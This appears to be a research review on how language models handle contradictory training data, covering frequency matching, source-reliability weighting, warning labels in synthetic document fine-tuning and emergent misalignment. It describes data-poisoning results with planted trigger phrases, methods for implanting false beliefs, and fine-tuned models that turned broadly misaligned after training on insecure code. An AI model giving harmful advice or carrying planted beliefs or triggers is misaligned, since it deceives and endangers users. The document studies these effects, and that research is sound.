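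Splitting affects generated answers too. When Krestnikov had the models solve new problems by greedy decoding, those trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent at 86 million parameters, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with coherent errors. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes why a model can outperform its sources in this way. If the sources make uncorrelated errors, their most common answer is usually right, and low-temperature sampling selects it. The model only needs to have learned how often each answer occurs. The advantage disappears when the sources all make the same mistake.

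### When the false answer is in the majority

With one false rule, each problem has only one incorrect solution, so the incorrect answers are not split among alternatives. Krestnikov varied the proportion of solutions that followed the false rule in this setting, using the 3.5-million-parameter model and the corpus with one solution per problem. When the proportion was 60 per cent, the false solution won 72 per cent of comparisons. At 70 per cent it won 85 per cent, and at 80 per cent it won 90 per cent.

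Although 72 is more than 60, these figures do not establish that the model followed the majority, because a win rate is not a probability. If a model gave the false solution a probability of exactly 60 per cent on every problem, it would match the training frequencies, but the false solution would win every comparison. The false solution would also win every comparison if the model gave it 99 per cent. A win rate of 72 per cent shows only that the model favoured the false solution on most problems and the correct one on the rest.

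If the log-odds for the false solution vary across problems along a bell curve centred on the value that frequency matching predicts, moderate scatter would reproduce the results. For a 60:40 split, the centre is log(60/40), or 0.41, and a standard deviation of 0.7 gives a win rate of 72 per cent. For an 80:20 split, the centre is 1.39, and a standard deviation of 1.1 gives 90 per cent. Majority following would also reproduce the results, but with more scatter. For example, a centre of 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 99 per cent, gives the 72 per cent rate if the standard deviation is 7.8. Krestnikov reports only win rates for these unequal splits, and they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

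An answer can also win by a very small margin. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 false statements per country, a small Qwen2.5 model still gave the true capital a higher probability in 15 of 33 cases. In those cases its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) favoured the true capital by 0.15, down from 18.4 in a model trained only on true statements. In the other cases it favoured the false capital by 0.30. Counting wins would put the two groups of cases in opposite categories, although the model gave the true and false capitals similar probabilities in both.

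### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Predictability might explain why models treat random and coherent errors differently, if complexity doesn't. Krestnikov tested this with multiplication problems, where each false answer was the true product plus an offset. In the central comparison, the offset came from a fixed table of ten, and only the rule for choosing it changed. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers being multiplied determined the offset, so a model could in principle predict the false answer exactly. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. The models used the Qwen3 design, ranged from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and were tested on problems they hadn't seen. Frequency matching again gives 50 per cent (at most 51.3 after a small correction).

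| How the program chose the false answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million | Correct answer's share, 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From all the numbers in the problem, which no model learned | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From three last digits | 48.8% | not run |
| From two last digits | 49.2% | not run |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By one false rule throughout | 49.9% | 49.3% |

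(The versions in the first two rows drew on a larger set of false answers than the table of ten, about 17 per problem on average.)

The correct answer's share thus rose when the errors were unpredictable and fell when the model could partly predict them. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1 per cent against the false answer that the one-digit rule selected. Its overall share fell below 50 per cent because the model also gave probability to other false answers. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model had moved towards the false system or had only become less sure of the correct answer. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned multiplication equally well.

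The safest reading is that gradient descent slightly discounts errors with no learnable pattern, but gives a consistent false system weight roughly in proportion to its share of the data. In the hidden-city test, if 30 per cent of the distances fit London, a model that has learned where London is can predict all of those distances. The errors are therefore coherent, and nothing in these results suggests that training would discount them.

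A partial parallel is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) started with documents that were vague about the claim, contradicted the intended story in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". The researchers had Anthropic's model Claude revise one feature of the documents at a time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim directly did more to implant the belief than making the documents look realistic. However, the contradictions were scattered flaws, and the experiment didn't include a consistent rival story.

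### Contradictory facts in trained models

The closest counterpart in larger models is an experiment in *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025). The researchers further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-known facts, written in styles ranging from news to forum posts. The false statements were plausible, such as that Marseille is the capital of France. They made up 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of the statements.

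When 10 per cent of the training statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. The rate was 27 to 33 per cent when half were false, and above 55 per cent when 90 or 100 per cent were, reaching about 64 per cent in the largest model. Typically another 25 to 35 per cent of responses gave neither answer clearly. Among the remaining responses, roughly 7 to 14 per cent were false when 10 per cent of the training statements were false, and 36 to 51 per cent when half were, not far from the proportions in training.

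The even split is the most informative condition. On the single-value reading, if true and false statements are equally reliable, equal numbers of each cancel and leave the prior unchanged. These models already knew the facts, so a reasoner following that reading would have kept giving the true answers. The models instead shifted towards false answers, as we would expect if training pulls a model towards the proportions in its data.

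However, these are averages over many facts and phrasings, so a false-answer rate of 30 per cent could also mean that the model had switched completely on 30 per cent of the facts. Churina and colleagues favour a similar interpretation. They found that preferences stayed stable for long stretches of training and then flipped abruptly, while the proportion of ambiguous responses hardly changed. But their measure of preference records only which answer is more probable, so even a gradual change would appear as an abrupt flip when the two probabilities cross.

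Their continuous measure is the model's score for the first token of the true answer minus its score for the first token of the false one, which equals the log-odds between them. In the last layer, the average was between +3 and +4 with 10 per cent false statements, about −1.5 with half, −4.5 with 90 per cent and −7.3 with 100 per cent. Frequency matching would give +2.2, 0 and −2.2 for the first three. The averages at 10 and 90 per cent are more extreme, which is some evidence that the model follows the majority. But individual questions varied widely, and a few with extreme log-odds can shift the average a lot. The negative average at the even split also favours the false answer, which is hard to reconcile with the generated answers, only about a third of which were false.

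Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, continued the training of four models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. The researchers converted the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token and computed their entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell steadily up to layer 40 of 48, whether or not the training data contained conflicts. In the last layers, it kept falling towards 0 in the model trained without conflicts but rose towards 1 in the model trained with them. If the unit is bits, an even split between two answers has an entropy of 1, whereas a model that had picked one biography from each pair would have had an entropy near 0. The other three models showed a similar pattern. Because the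 ratio of conflicting answers was always one to one, the experiment can't show what happens to a minority answer.

Evidence from ordinary pre-training is only correlational. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studied topics with two competing accounts, both verified, and counted the web documents that support each. The larger the gap between the counts, the more often models recalled only the dominant account. Models recalled both accounts 15 percentage points more often with a one-standard-deviation increase in documents for the less common account. The researchers used their own web corpus as a stand-in for the models' training data, which developers rarely disclose. Models forgetting rare accounts would explain these results at least as well as models weighing and rejecting them.

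### Thresholds in mixing ratios

A model's answers can change suddenly as the proportion of some material in its training data passes a certain point, even when nothing in the data conflicts. Such a jump therefore need not mean that the model is following the majority. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the mixture. Models with 70 million parameters memorised almost nothing while the share was 25 per cent or less and began to improve only above 30 per cent. For models with 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero when the share was 30 per cent and 80 per cent when it was 40 per cent.

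More repetition didn't help below the threshold. At a 20 per cent share, Gu and colleagues kept training the smaller model until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy stayed near zero. They explain this by limited capacity. A network can store only so much, and the loss falls fastest when each unit of capacity is used for whatever reduces it most. Below the threshold, learning more about general web text always reduces the loss more than learning biographies. Above it, learning biographies reduces the loss more, and the model learns many of them at once. The threshold falls as models get larger.

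In a conflict experiment, a capacity threshold could look like majority following. A small model might give the majority answer only because it failed to learn the minority answer at all, which involves no weighing of evidence. To rule this out, a researcher can train a model on the minority items without the contrary ones, at the same share of the whole mixture, and check that it learns them.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) claim in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* that fine-tuning has a threshold at 50 per cent correct data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent were correct. The claim is weak. In the abstract they state that 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data damages performance dramatically, but in the results section they call the effect of the same amount insignificant. They also report that performance in three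 of the four subjects improved most sharply between 10 and 25 per cent correct data, well below the claimed threshold. GPT-4o already answered 96 to 100 per cent of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning, so a minority of correct examples may have been enough to preserve its existing knowledge.

### Whether the count or the share matters

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a training set, seems to contradict the idea that proportions matter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a model picks up the planted behaviour depends on the number of planted documents and very little on their share of the data. Models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters needed about the same number, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text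 as the smallest. Fine-tuning experiments gave a similar result.

The planted behaviour in these experiments was a response to a particular phrase that the ordinary data didn't contain. The planted examples therefore made up 100 per cent of the examples containing that phrase, however much ordinary text was added. The loss derivation for frequency matching applies to each prompt separately, so it gives no reason to expect unrelated text to dilute their effect. Contradictory distances for City 50337 are different, because they give different answers to the same questions.

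This is still in some tension with the capacity thresholds, since Gu and colleagues found that thousands of repetitions can fail to produce memorisation when the material's share of the training data is too low. The amount of material probably explains much of the difference. A single response to a single phrase takes up very little capacity, while the biography experiments asked small models to store several facts about each of hundreds of thousands of people. Gu and colleagues also found that the model memorised more biographies when it was trained on a random subset of them, so that each one appeared more often.

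A conflict experiment should therefore report the number of items on each side, the ratio between them, and their share of the whole training mixture. None of the experiments on contradictory facts described here changed the number of items while holding the ratio fixed. That comparison would distinguish a model that sums evidence as a Bayesian would from one that matches the frequencies of the answers in its training data.

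### From training from scratch to fine-tuning

Krestnikov's models learned the correct and the false rules at the same time, but a fine-tuned model begins with a great deal of knowledge, so it rarely starts out neutral between the two answers. Churina and colleagues found that answers shifted most towards the false one for concrete facts that appear often in ordinary text, and less for specialised facts. That doesn't fit a simple account in which frequent evidence in pre-training produces a firm prior, because answers about common facts would then shift least.

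Fine-tuning may also allow more memorisation. A large pre-trained model that goes through a small dataset several times can memorise the answer to every training question, including random errors, and its answers to those questions would then approach the training proportions. Krestnikov's models with 418 million parameters or more were trained on less than half of their corpus and tested on new problems, so memorising individual answers could not have helped them. They still showed the small preference for correct answers over random errors. That preference might depend on the network's design, because a GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size scored only 51.2 per cent, compared with 56.8 per cent for the Qwen3 design.

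In a pre-trained model, a new answer to one question also has to spread to many related questions. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game. The trained model answers seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule uses the answers to pick one of eight cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. In the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for models trained on true statements.

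Many of the additional errors favoured neither the true capital nor the false one. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate of correct picks fell from 88.1 to 61.7 per cent, while picks of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the rule may select a third city that the training never linked to France. A reasoner with a single posterior would answer all seven questions from the same beliefs. These results are therefore evidence against one coherent belief about the capital, even though answers to the direct question suggest near-certainty.

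Further training can damage a model whether the training statements are true or false. In one set of runs by Tian and Rizoiu, Llama and Gemma models trained only on true statements answered every direct question correctly but failed most decisions that they had to write out. A Qwen3.5 model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower on a general knowledge test than before, but a model trained on the true capitals lost only 0.31 points less, a difference within the range of chance. Most of the decline therefore cannot be attributed to the false statements.

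## Weighing conflicting evidence by source, style and explicit warnings

Most of the contradictory statements in these experiments carried no reliable sign of their source, so a model had little reason to give one more weight than another. Ordinary text often carries signs that a coherent reasoner would use, such as a newspaper's name, careless spelling or an opening notice that the contents are untrue.

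### How much a source should count

The earlier formula for the single-value reading gave every item the same reliability r. If reliability differs between items, each gets its own value:

log-odds after = log-odds before + Σᵢ sᵢ log(rᵢ / (1 − rᵢ))

where sᵢ is +1 for an item that points to Paris and −1 for one that points to London. Suppose that a survey office is right 95 per cent of the time and posts on a web forum are right 60 per cent of the time. A survey entry multiplies the odds of its city by 19, and a post multiplies them by only 1.5. From even odds, one survey entry for Paris and five posts for London give odds of 2.5 to 1 for Paris, although five of the six items favour London. London takes the lead only with the eighth post, and only if the posts are independent.

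When there are two candidate cities, a source that is right half the time provides no evidence for either, however often it reports. If a source is right only 10 per cent of the time, each of its reports for London multiplies the odds of Paris by 9. An accurate label reading "the following is false" should likewise make a report for London count as evidence for Paris.

A reasoner usually has to learn how reliable a source is from questions whose answers the reasoner can check. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally probable at first, the expected reliability is 0.5, and the source's first report should change nothing. After 9 correct reports out of 10, the expected reliability is 10/12, and the next report favors its claim by 5 to 1. After 36 out of 40, the next report favors its claim by 7.4 to 1. If two unknown sources contradict each other on every question and no answers are available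 from elsewhere, they remain equally credible.

The training loss contains no term for reliability, but the model conditions on a source's name along with the rest of the text. It can learn that TechNews reports Paris and BusinessNews reports London without conflict, because these are different prompts with different answers. The derivation of frequency matching therefore does not predict the answer to a question that names neither source, which depends on how the model generalises.

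### A news source with a track record

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested this with 60 invented chatbots. Each chatbot had two descriptions that assigned it different tasks, one attributed to "TechNews" and the other to "BusinessNews". For 40 of them, the training data also included unattributed descriptions, each matching one of the two outlets. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these descriptions that it matched. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the whole set and then asked it, without naming an outlet, what the other 20 chatbots do.

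The second column of the table gives the probability that an ideal reasoner with a uniform prior would assign to the TechNews version after seeing the 40 checkable cases.

| Reliability of TechNews | Ideal probability of the TechNews version | Test answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 98% |
| 90% | 88% | 100% |
| 75% | 74% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |

The model clearly used the track record. The figures of 100 and 92 per cent are higher than the ideal probabilities, but they are percentages of answers and don't measure how confident the model was. The 60 per cent in the last row may mean that GPT-3 already preferred a technology outlet on the subject of chatbots, or it may be chance, since there were only 20 test chatbots and five training runs.

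The feedback in this design was unusually direct. Two thirds of the chatbots had unattributed descriptions, and linking those descriptions to TechNews lowered a model's training loss. The test question was also unattributed, so the same link produced the answer. The test covered only recall of the descriptions. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave as the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive.

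### Tags that mark useful text

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can learn in one round of fine-tuning how much to take from documents in the next. They used random strings as tags to indicate which text in a synthetic dataset was useful. In further fine-tuning, the model made more use of new text that carried the tag for useful text. They call this implicit meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn without being explicitly trained to do so.

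"Useful" here means helpful for predicting other training text. Krasheninnikov gives the example of two invented definitions, one in a Wikipedia article ("bgn" means Charles Darwin) and one on the anonymous message board 4chan ("qwe" means Marie Curie). A person who has learned to trust Wikipedia more would absorb the first more readily. In the experiments, it was enough for new text to share features with text that had helped before, even if the new text itself didn't help predict anything.

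This can happen even though the plain gradient step has no setting for trust, because the gradient depends on the current weights, which earlier training has shaped. The same sentence can therefore change a model's later answers a lot or a little depending on the tag in front of it. In terms of the multipliers mᵢ introduced earlier, training on tagged data would change the multipliers for later items. A workshop version of the research, *Meta- (out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), offers two hypotheses about the cause. One concerns the way models store knowledge in their weights. The other is that gradient descent has a built-in tendency to align gradients, so that a step that improves predictions on one batch also improves them on others.

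Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in pre-trained language models, in models trained from scratch and in an image task. Larger models and smaller batches tended to strengthen it. The effect of batch size matters for the Bayesian reading because a posterior depends on the evidence, not on how many examples are in each batch.

### Formal and careless biographies

The models had not seen the tags and outlets before fine-tuning. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether models already have preferences before fine-tuning. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two sets of facts, which disagreed about birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Each set appeared in five biographies, and the two sets were written in different styles. After fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B for five epochs, they compared the probabilities it assigned to two short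 test sentences, one for each version of a fact. A style's preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which its version was more probable, so 50 means no preference.

| Comparison | Average score of the first style | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 55.0 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 52.5 |
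| Good and poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 54.0 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.3 |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong (64.8) when the test sentences imitated a novel, so it wasn't due to the test resembling a newspaper. There was also a preference for newspapers over social media, with scores of 77.3 in Pythia-6.9B and 57.2 and 60.1 in two Chinese models tested in Chinese. The preference grew with model size in the Pythia family.

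Trust is only one possible explanation for this preference. Even without conflicting evidence, LLaMA-2 learned facts from newspaper and scientific texts faster and ended up more accurate on them. Li, Cao and colleagues treat this as a further sign of preference, but it could also be what causes the preference. A novel-style biography puts the birth date in an ornate sentence that begins "Once upon a time", and a model that learns less from such a sentence will favour the conflicting version even if it doesn't assess the source's reliability. The differences between facts also suggest this explanation. A reasoner who trusted newspapers more than novels would presumably trust them about employers as well as birth dates, yet the scores were 55.0 for employers and 80.1 for birth dates. Like Krestnikov's win rates, these scores also don't show how far apart the two probabilities were.

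The second half of the paper is stronger evidence for source weighting, because the researchers created the preference themselves. They began each biography with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. Some people had one A biography, one contradictory B biography, and neutral biographies that supported one or the other. The test people had only the A and B biographies. When the neutral biographies split evenly, the score on the test people stayed near 50. As the split moved towards A, the score for A rose. The same happened when the groups differed only in whether an invented newspaper's volume number was below or above 1,000, so the model didn't need a fixed word to recognise the source. At a 9:1 split, the preference kept growing until about the tenth epoch.

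The same method also changed the style preference the model already had. Neutral biographies that supported newspapers and novels equally erased it, and a 9:1 majority for novels reversed it. The sentence templates hadn't changed, so ease of learning can't explain the reversal. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that models track how consistent each kind of text is with the rest of their data. They also conclude that pre-training may have produced the original preference in this way, though they didn't run the costly experiment that would test it.

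A reasoner on the single-value reading would respond to the reversal data much as the model did, but not to the even split. When equal numbers of neutral biographies support each version, they give no information about which version is right, so they can't show which style is more reliable. The reasoner should therefore keep any existing trust in newspapers. The model lost that trust, which makes more sense if it learns how well each style predicts other text, since both styles predict it equally well here. "Useful" also means predictive of other text in the tag experiments. Predictive value and reliability will look the same in data where accurate text agrees with most other text.

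### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

These three studies used GPT-3, LLaMA-2 and other models now several generations old, mostly with short texts about invented people or chatbots. Later work has largely moved to synthetic document fine-tuning, training newer models on tens of thousands of full-length documents that contradict something the models already know.

The procedure in *Believe It or Not* started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the chosen claim was true. A language model then listed types of documents that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, generated ideas for specific documents, wrote them and revised each one once. The standard set had 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result, with a separate run for each claim.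 The 24 claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity.

They then tested how deeply the model had taken in the claim. For example, they checked whether a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F would use 450 when writing software for a smart oven. They also checked whether it would keep to 450 when told that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Most claims held up in these tests, although the most absurd ones were fragile. Claims that were more plausible beforehand held up better, as they should if plausibility acts as a prior. The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures.

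Apparent credibility mattered much less. The researchers revised the finished documents by replacing the invented people and institutions with famous ones, replacing them with believable fictional ones, removing all affiliations, or putting the technical language into lay terms. The first three changes made no difference. Lay language lowered belief on some tests, especially one in which the model is given a technical account of each version and must choose the more likely one. This is consistent with the preference for formal text, but the rewriting often made the documents more generic too, so the cause isn't clear.

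This is weaker evidence against reliability weighting than it may appear. Each run used one level of credibility throughout, so the model never had to choose between a famous institute and an anonymous page. There were also so many documents that their reliability should hardly matter. If each document were independent and right only 51 per cent of the time, 40,000 of them would raise the log-odds by 1,600, enough to overwhelm any ordinary prior. The documents are not independent, since they all come from one description. The implanted claims typically took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A test in that range that set credible documents against dubious ones would be more informative.

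### Documents that declare themselves false

Warnings are a harder test, because documents labeled as false shouldn't persuade anyone, however many there are. *Believe It or Not* put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also summarized exactly which parts were untrue. Both notices reduced belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the rest. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notice.

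Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this with more emphatic warnings in *Negation Neglect*. They chose six claims that the models could already identify as false, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. They surrounded each document with several sentences stating that the story was fabricated and that nobody should believe it. A stricter version added a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on each claim and asked it 50 questions, some of them indirect. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

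| Condition | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Fine-tuned on documents with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| Same warned documents placed in the prompt, no fine-tuning | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuned on documents that also give the true version | 39.9% |
| Fine-tuned on documents that deny the claim within the sentence (two claims) | 0% and 7% |

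Fine-tuning on documents without warnings raised the belief rate by 89.9 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by only 3.8 points. Placing reminders around every sentence did no better. The researchers found the same effect in Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen3.5 model. In the smaller Qwen model, training on documents that called the claim fiction, or gave it a 3 per cent chance of being true, raised the belief rate from 12.0 per cent to over 97 per cent. One model also began to behave in harmful ways after training on conversations that showed such behaviour and were labelled as examples to avoid, though not every model did.

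A Bayesian who ignored the warnings would see thousands of documents asserting the claim and come to believe it, much as the fine-tuned models did. One who trusted the warnings would have stayed near 2.5 per cent or gone lower. When given the same documents in its prompt, the model came much closer to the second response. There is one coherent way for even a trusted warning to raise belief. Someone who has never imagined that the queen wrote a programming textbook may infer from an emphatic denial that somebody says she did. But that reasoning also applies to "the queen did not write a Python textbook", and documents phrased like that produced almost no belief, so the warnings' meaning can't explain the result. Their position in the text evidently matters a great deal.

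The 7 per cent figure has a separate explanation. It concerns Brennan Holloway, an invented man who the documents said was not a dentist. The trained model denied that he was a dentist in open answers but still filled in blanks with "dentist". When the researchers stopped training on words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6 per cent. This looks like a small-scale case of the stored association described earlier as an alternative to the Bayesian reading.

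### Why a warning changes so little

Training a model on a document makes each of the document's words more probable given the words before it. Even when an article that presents Sheeran's victory as real has a warning at the top, the model has to predict the details of that victory to lower the loss. It could do so by learning that articles with such warnings contain this particular falsehood, or by learning that Sheeran won and, separately, that these articles carry warnings. Either would fit the data. But in a sentence with "did not win", the denial is among the words the model learns to predict.

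Mayne and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to predict documents that carry warnings without coming to believe the claim in them. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3.5 model on documents about an eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings that the claim was false. At the same time, they trained it on the original model's answers to 150 questions, and none of those answers endorsed the claim. The model learned to predict the documents while denying the eruption. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same value it reached without the extra answers. When the researchers removed those answers and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly. They infer that gradient descent is biased towards representing the claim as true, but do not settle where that bias comes from.

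Both solutions fit the documents with equal loss, so on the Bayesian reading the likelihood, in so far as the loss measures it, can't explain the bias towards belief. The bias could still be called a prior, but the same model rejects the claim before fine-tuning and also when the warned documents are in its prompt. The prior would therefore have to concern which weights are easy to reach rather than what is probable about volcanoes.

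One kind of label did stop the model from learning the false belief. *Believe It or Not* describes training a model on synthetic conversations in which the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start, set out a false story, called it false and told the model to pretend it was true. Without that prompt, the trained model no longer showed the belief. The researchers suggest that the training changed a role-playing part of the model but not its ordinary truthful character.

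A simpler explanation is that the false story was already in the prompt, so the model could copy the details from there without needing to store them in its weights. Mayne and colleagues report a short unpublished experiment consistent with this. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message, excluded that paragraph from the loss, and trained on complete documents as the replies. The model did not adopt the belief, even though it was not instructed to pretend. Both explanations could be right, but the simpler one requires no assumption about which character is speaking.

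### Whether learned reliability needs feedback

The older and newer results seem to disagree, since models learned to prefer an arbitrary group of newspaper names but ignored a paragraph stating that an article was a fabrication. A difference in the training data could explain this. In the experiments with outlets, tags and newspaper names, the label helped to predict other text. For example, a model that relied on TechNews made better predictions about the unattributed descriptions. In the warned documents, the warning did not help to predict text outside the document, and the text immediately after it supported the claim, so ignoring the warning did not make the model's predictions worse.

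The condition with corrections partly fits this account. Documents that named Noah Lyles as the real winner gave the model an alternative to Sheeran, and belief fell to 39.9 per cent, with the smallest falls for the more plausible claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) provides a further hint, from a case where a label increased belief. Its training documents covered many false facts, and each began with its own fact inside a tag, so the contents of the tag helped to predict the text that followed. The models learned to treat facts in that tag as true, including new ones. Belief kept rising with the number of facts in training, although on some tests it stayed below the level reached by fine-tuning on each fact separately. Because the new facts were in the prompt, this result shows that a model can learn what a label means, but it does not show that the label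 then controls what the model stores during further training.

Mayne and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that if pre-training teaches models to discount unreliable text, the skill either doesn't generalise broadly or is weaker than the earlier work suggested. They suspect that models have rarely been trained on documents annotated like theirs and so never learned to update on them. The obvious remedy is to supply the feedback by training on documents that carry warnings, covering many claims, together with other documents that plainly describe those claims as false. They tried this on a small scale and got mixed to negative results. These results count against the feedback account, but not decisively, because Li, Cao and colleagues needed about ten epochs and an overwhelming majority to get the full effect, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect depends on model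 and batch size.

Critics of the paper have questioned whether the result extends beyond this kind of fine-tuning. Some point out that models correctly identify Harry Potter as fictional, which would be strange if they ignored such information in pre-training. Mayne and colleagues reply that many documents describe the books and films as fiction, so the model doesn't depend on labels attached to the story. Others suggest that narrow data explains the result. In pre-training, a batch that contains a fabricated Olympic result may also contain the true one, so making the false answer more likely in every context would increase the loss on the true text. Fine-tuning on a single claim removes that pressure. Critics also suspect that LoRA is responsible, or that the learning rates were too high for gradient descent to approximate Bayesian learning. The effect was stable across LoRA ranks up to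 64, but the researchers haven't trained all the weights, and they agree that lower learning rates and more varied data are worth trying.

They also described, from memory, a run in which half the documents supported a claim and half denied it within the sentence. For the more absurd claims, the belief rate ended near zero. That is close to the prior, as the single-value reading predicts, whereas frequency matching would predict a rate closer to half. Churina and colleagues found the opposite for well-known facts, where an even split pulled models well away from the truth. Without published details, we can't tell whether the difference comes from the claims, the models or the length of the documents.

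Retracted scientific papers could provide a test outside the laboratory, because publishers often leave the text unchanged and add a short notice. In rough early checks, members of the team found cases where a model repeated a retracted finding when asked about the subject, but said the paper had been retracted when asked about the paper. They judged these results too hard to interpret, since the training data may also include copies from before the retraction and later commentary on the retraction.

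## Mixed evidence about the model's own character

So far the hidden variable has been either a fact about the world or the reliability of its source. Training examples can also be evidence about the model's own character, because a careful adviser and a malicious one would answer the same request differently. If fine-tuning resembles belief updating, training on bad answers might lead a model to represent its own character as malicious, and so to behave badly on subjects the training didn't cover.

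### Insecure code and the security-course control

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a spread they named emergent misalignment. How often it appears depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and colleagues saw it in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions but only 6 per cent of answers to the 48 they had registered in advance.

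Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One contained secure code for the same requests. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The researchers suggested that the second control was harmless because a well-meaning assistant could have written the same answers.

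The control result doesn't hold in every experiment. In *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the test questions were reworded to resemble the course requests, while GPT-4o models stayed at 0.3 per cent. In Nadaf's experiments with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, training on the course version produced more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) than training on insecure code did (1.8 to 5.2 per cent).

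Nadaf did find a difference between plain insecure code and the course version in the first gradient step. For 75 groups of questions, Nadaf calculated how much that step would raise the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. Plain insecure code raised it more in 69 per cent of the groups, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect the two shared. A first step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more strongly than either.

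The control result can also be explained without assuming that the model infers anything about an author. When a user asks for insecure code, the original model already gives such code a higher probability, so the loss is lower and training changes the weights less. But Nadaf found that a similar framing also changed the direction of the first training step, so weaker learning can't be the whole explanation.

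### What persona inference predicts

In the persona selection model, described earlier, a language model starts fine-tuning with a prior over characters that favours a helpful assistant. Unexplained security flaws are more typical of a malicious or subversive character than of a competent assistant, so training on them shifts probability towards malicious or subversive characters, who behave badly on every subject. If the user asked for the flaws, a helpful assistant would write them too, so they no longer distinguish between the characters.

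The log-odds formula gives a prediction for mixed data when there are two candidate authors, one careful and one malicious. Suppose the careful author gives harmful health advice once in a thousand answers and the malicious one gives it half the time. Each harmful answer multiplies the odds of malice by 500, while each good answer only halves them, because the malicious author also gives good answers half the time. The two effects balance when about 10 per cent of the answers are harmful. Security flaws are a weaker sign of malice, since well-meaning programmers often introduce them. If the careful author writes flawed code 20 per cent of the time and the malicious one 90 per cent, the effects balance when about 58 per cent of the code samples are flawed.

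With thousands of examples, this posterior would switch almost completely from one author to the other around the point where the evidence for the two is balanced. On the mixture reading, a reasoner would instead conclude that the assistant is sometimes careful and sometimes malicious, and broad misalignment would grow roughly in proportion to the share of bad answers.

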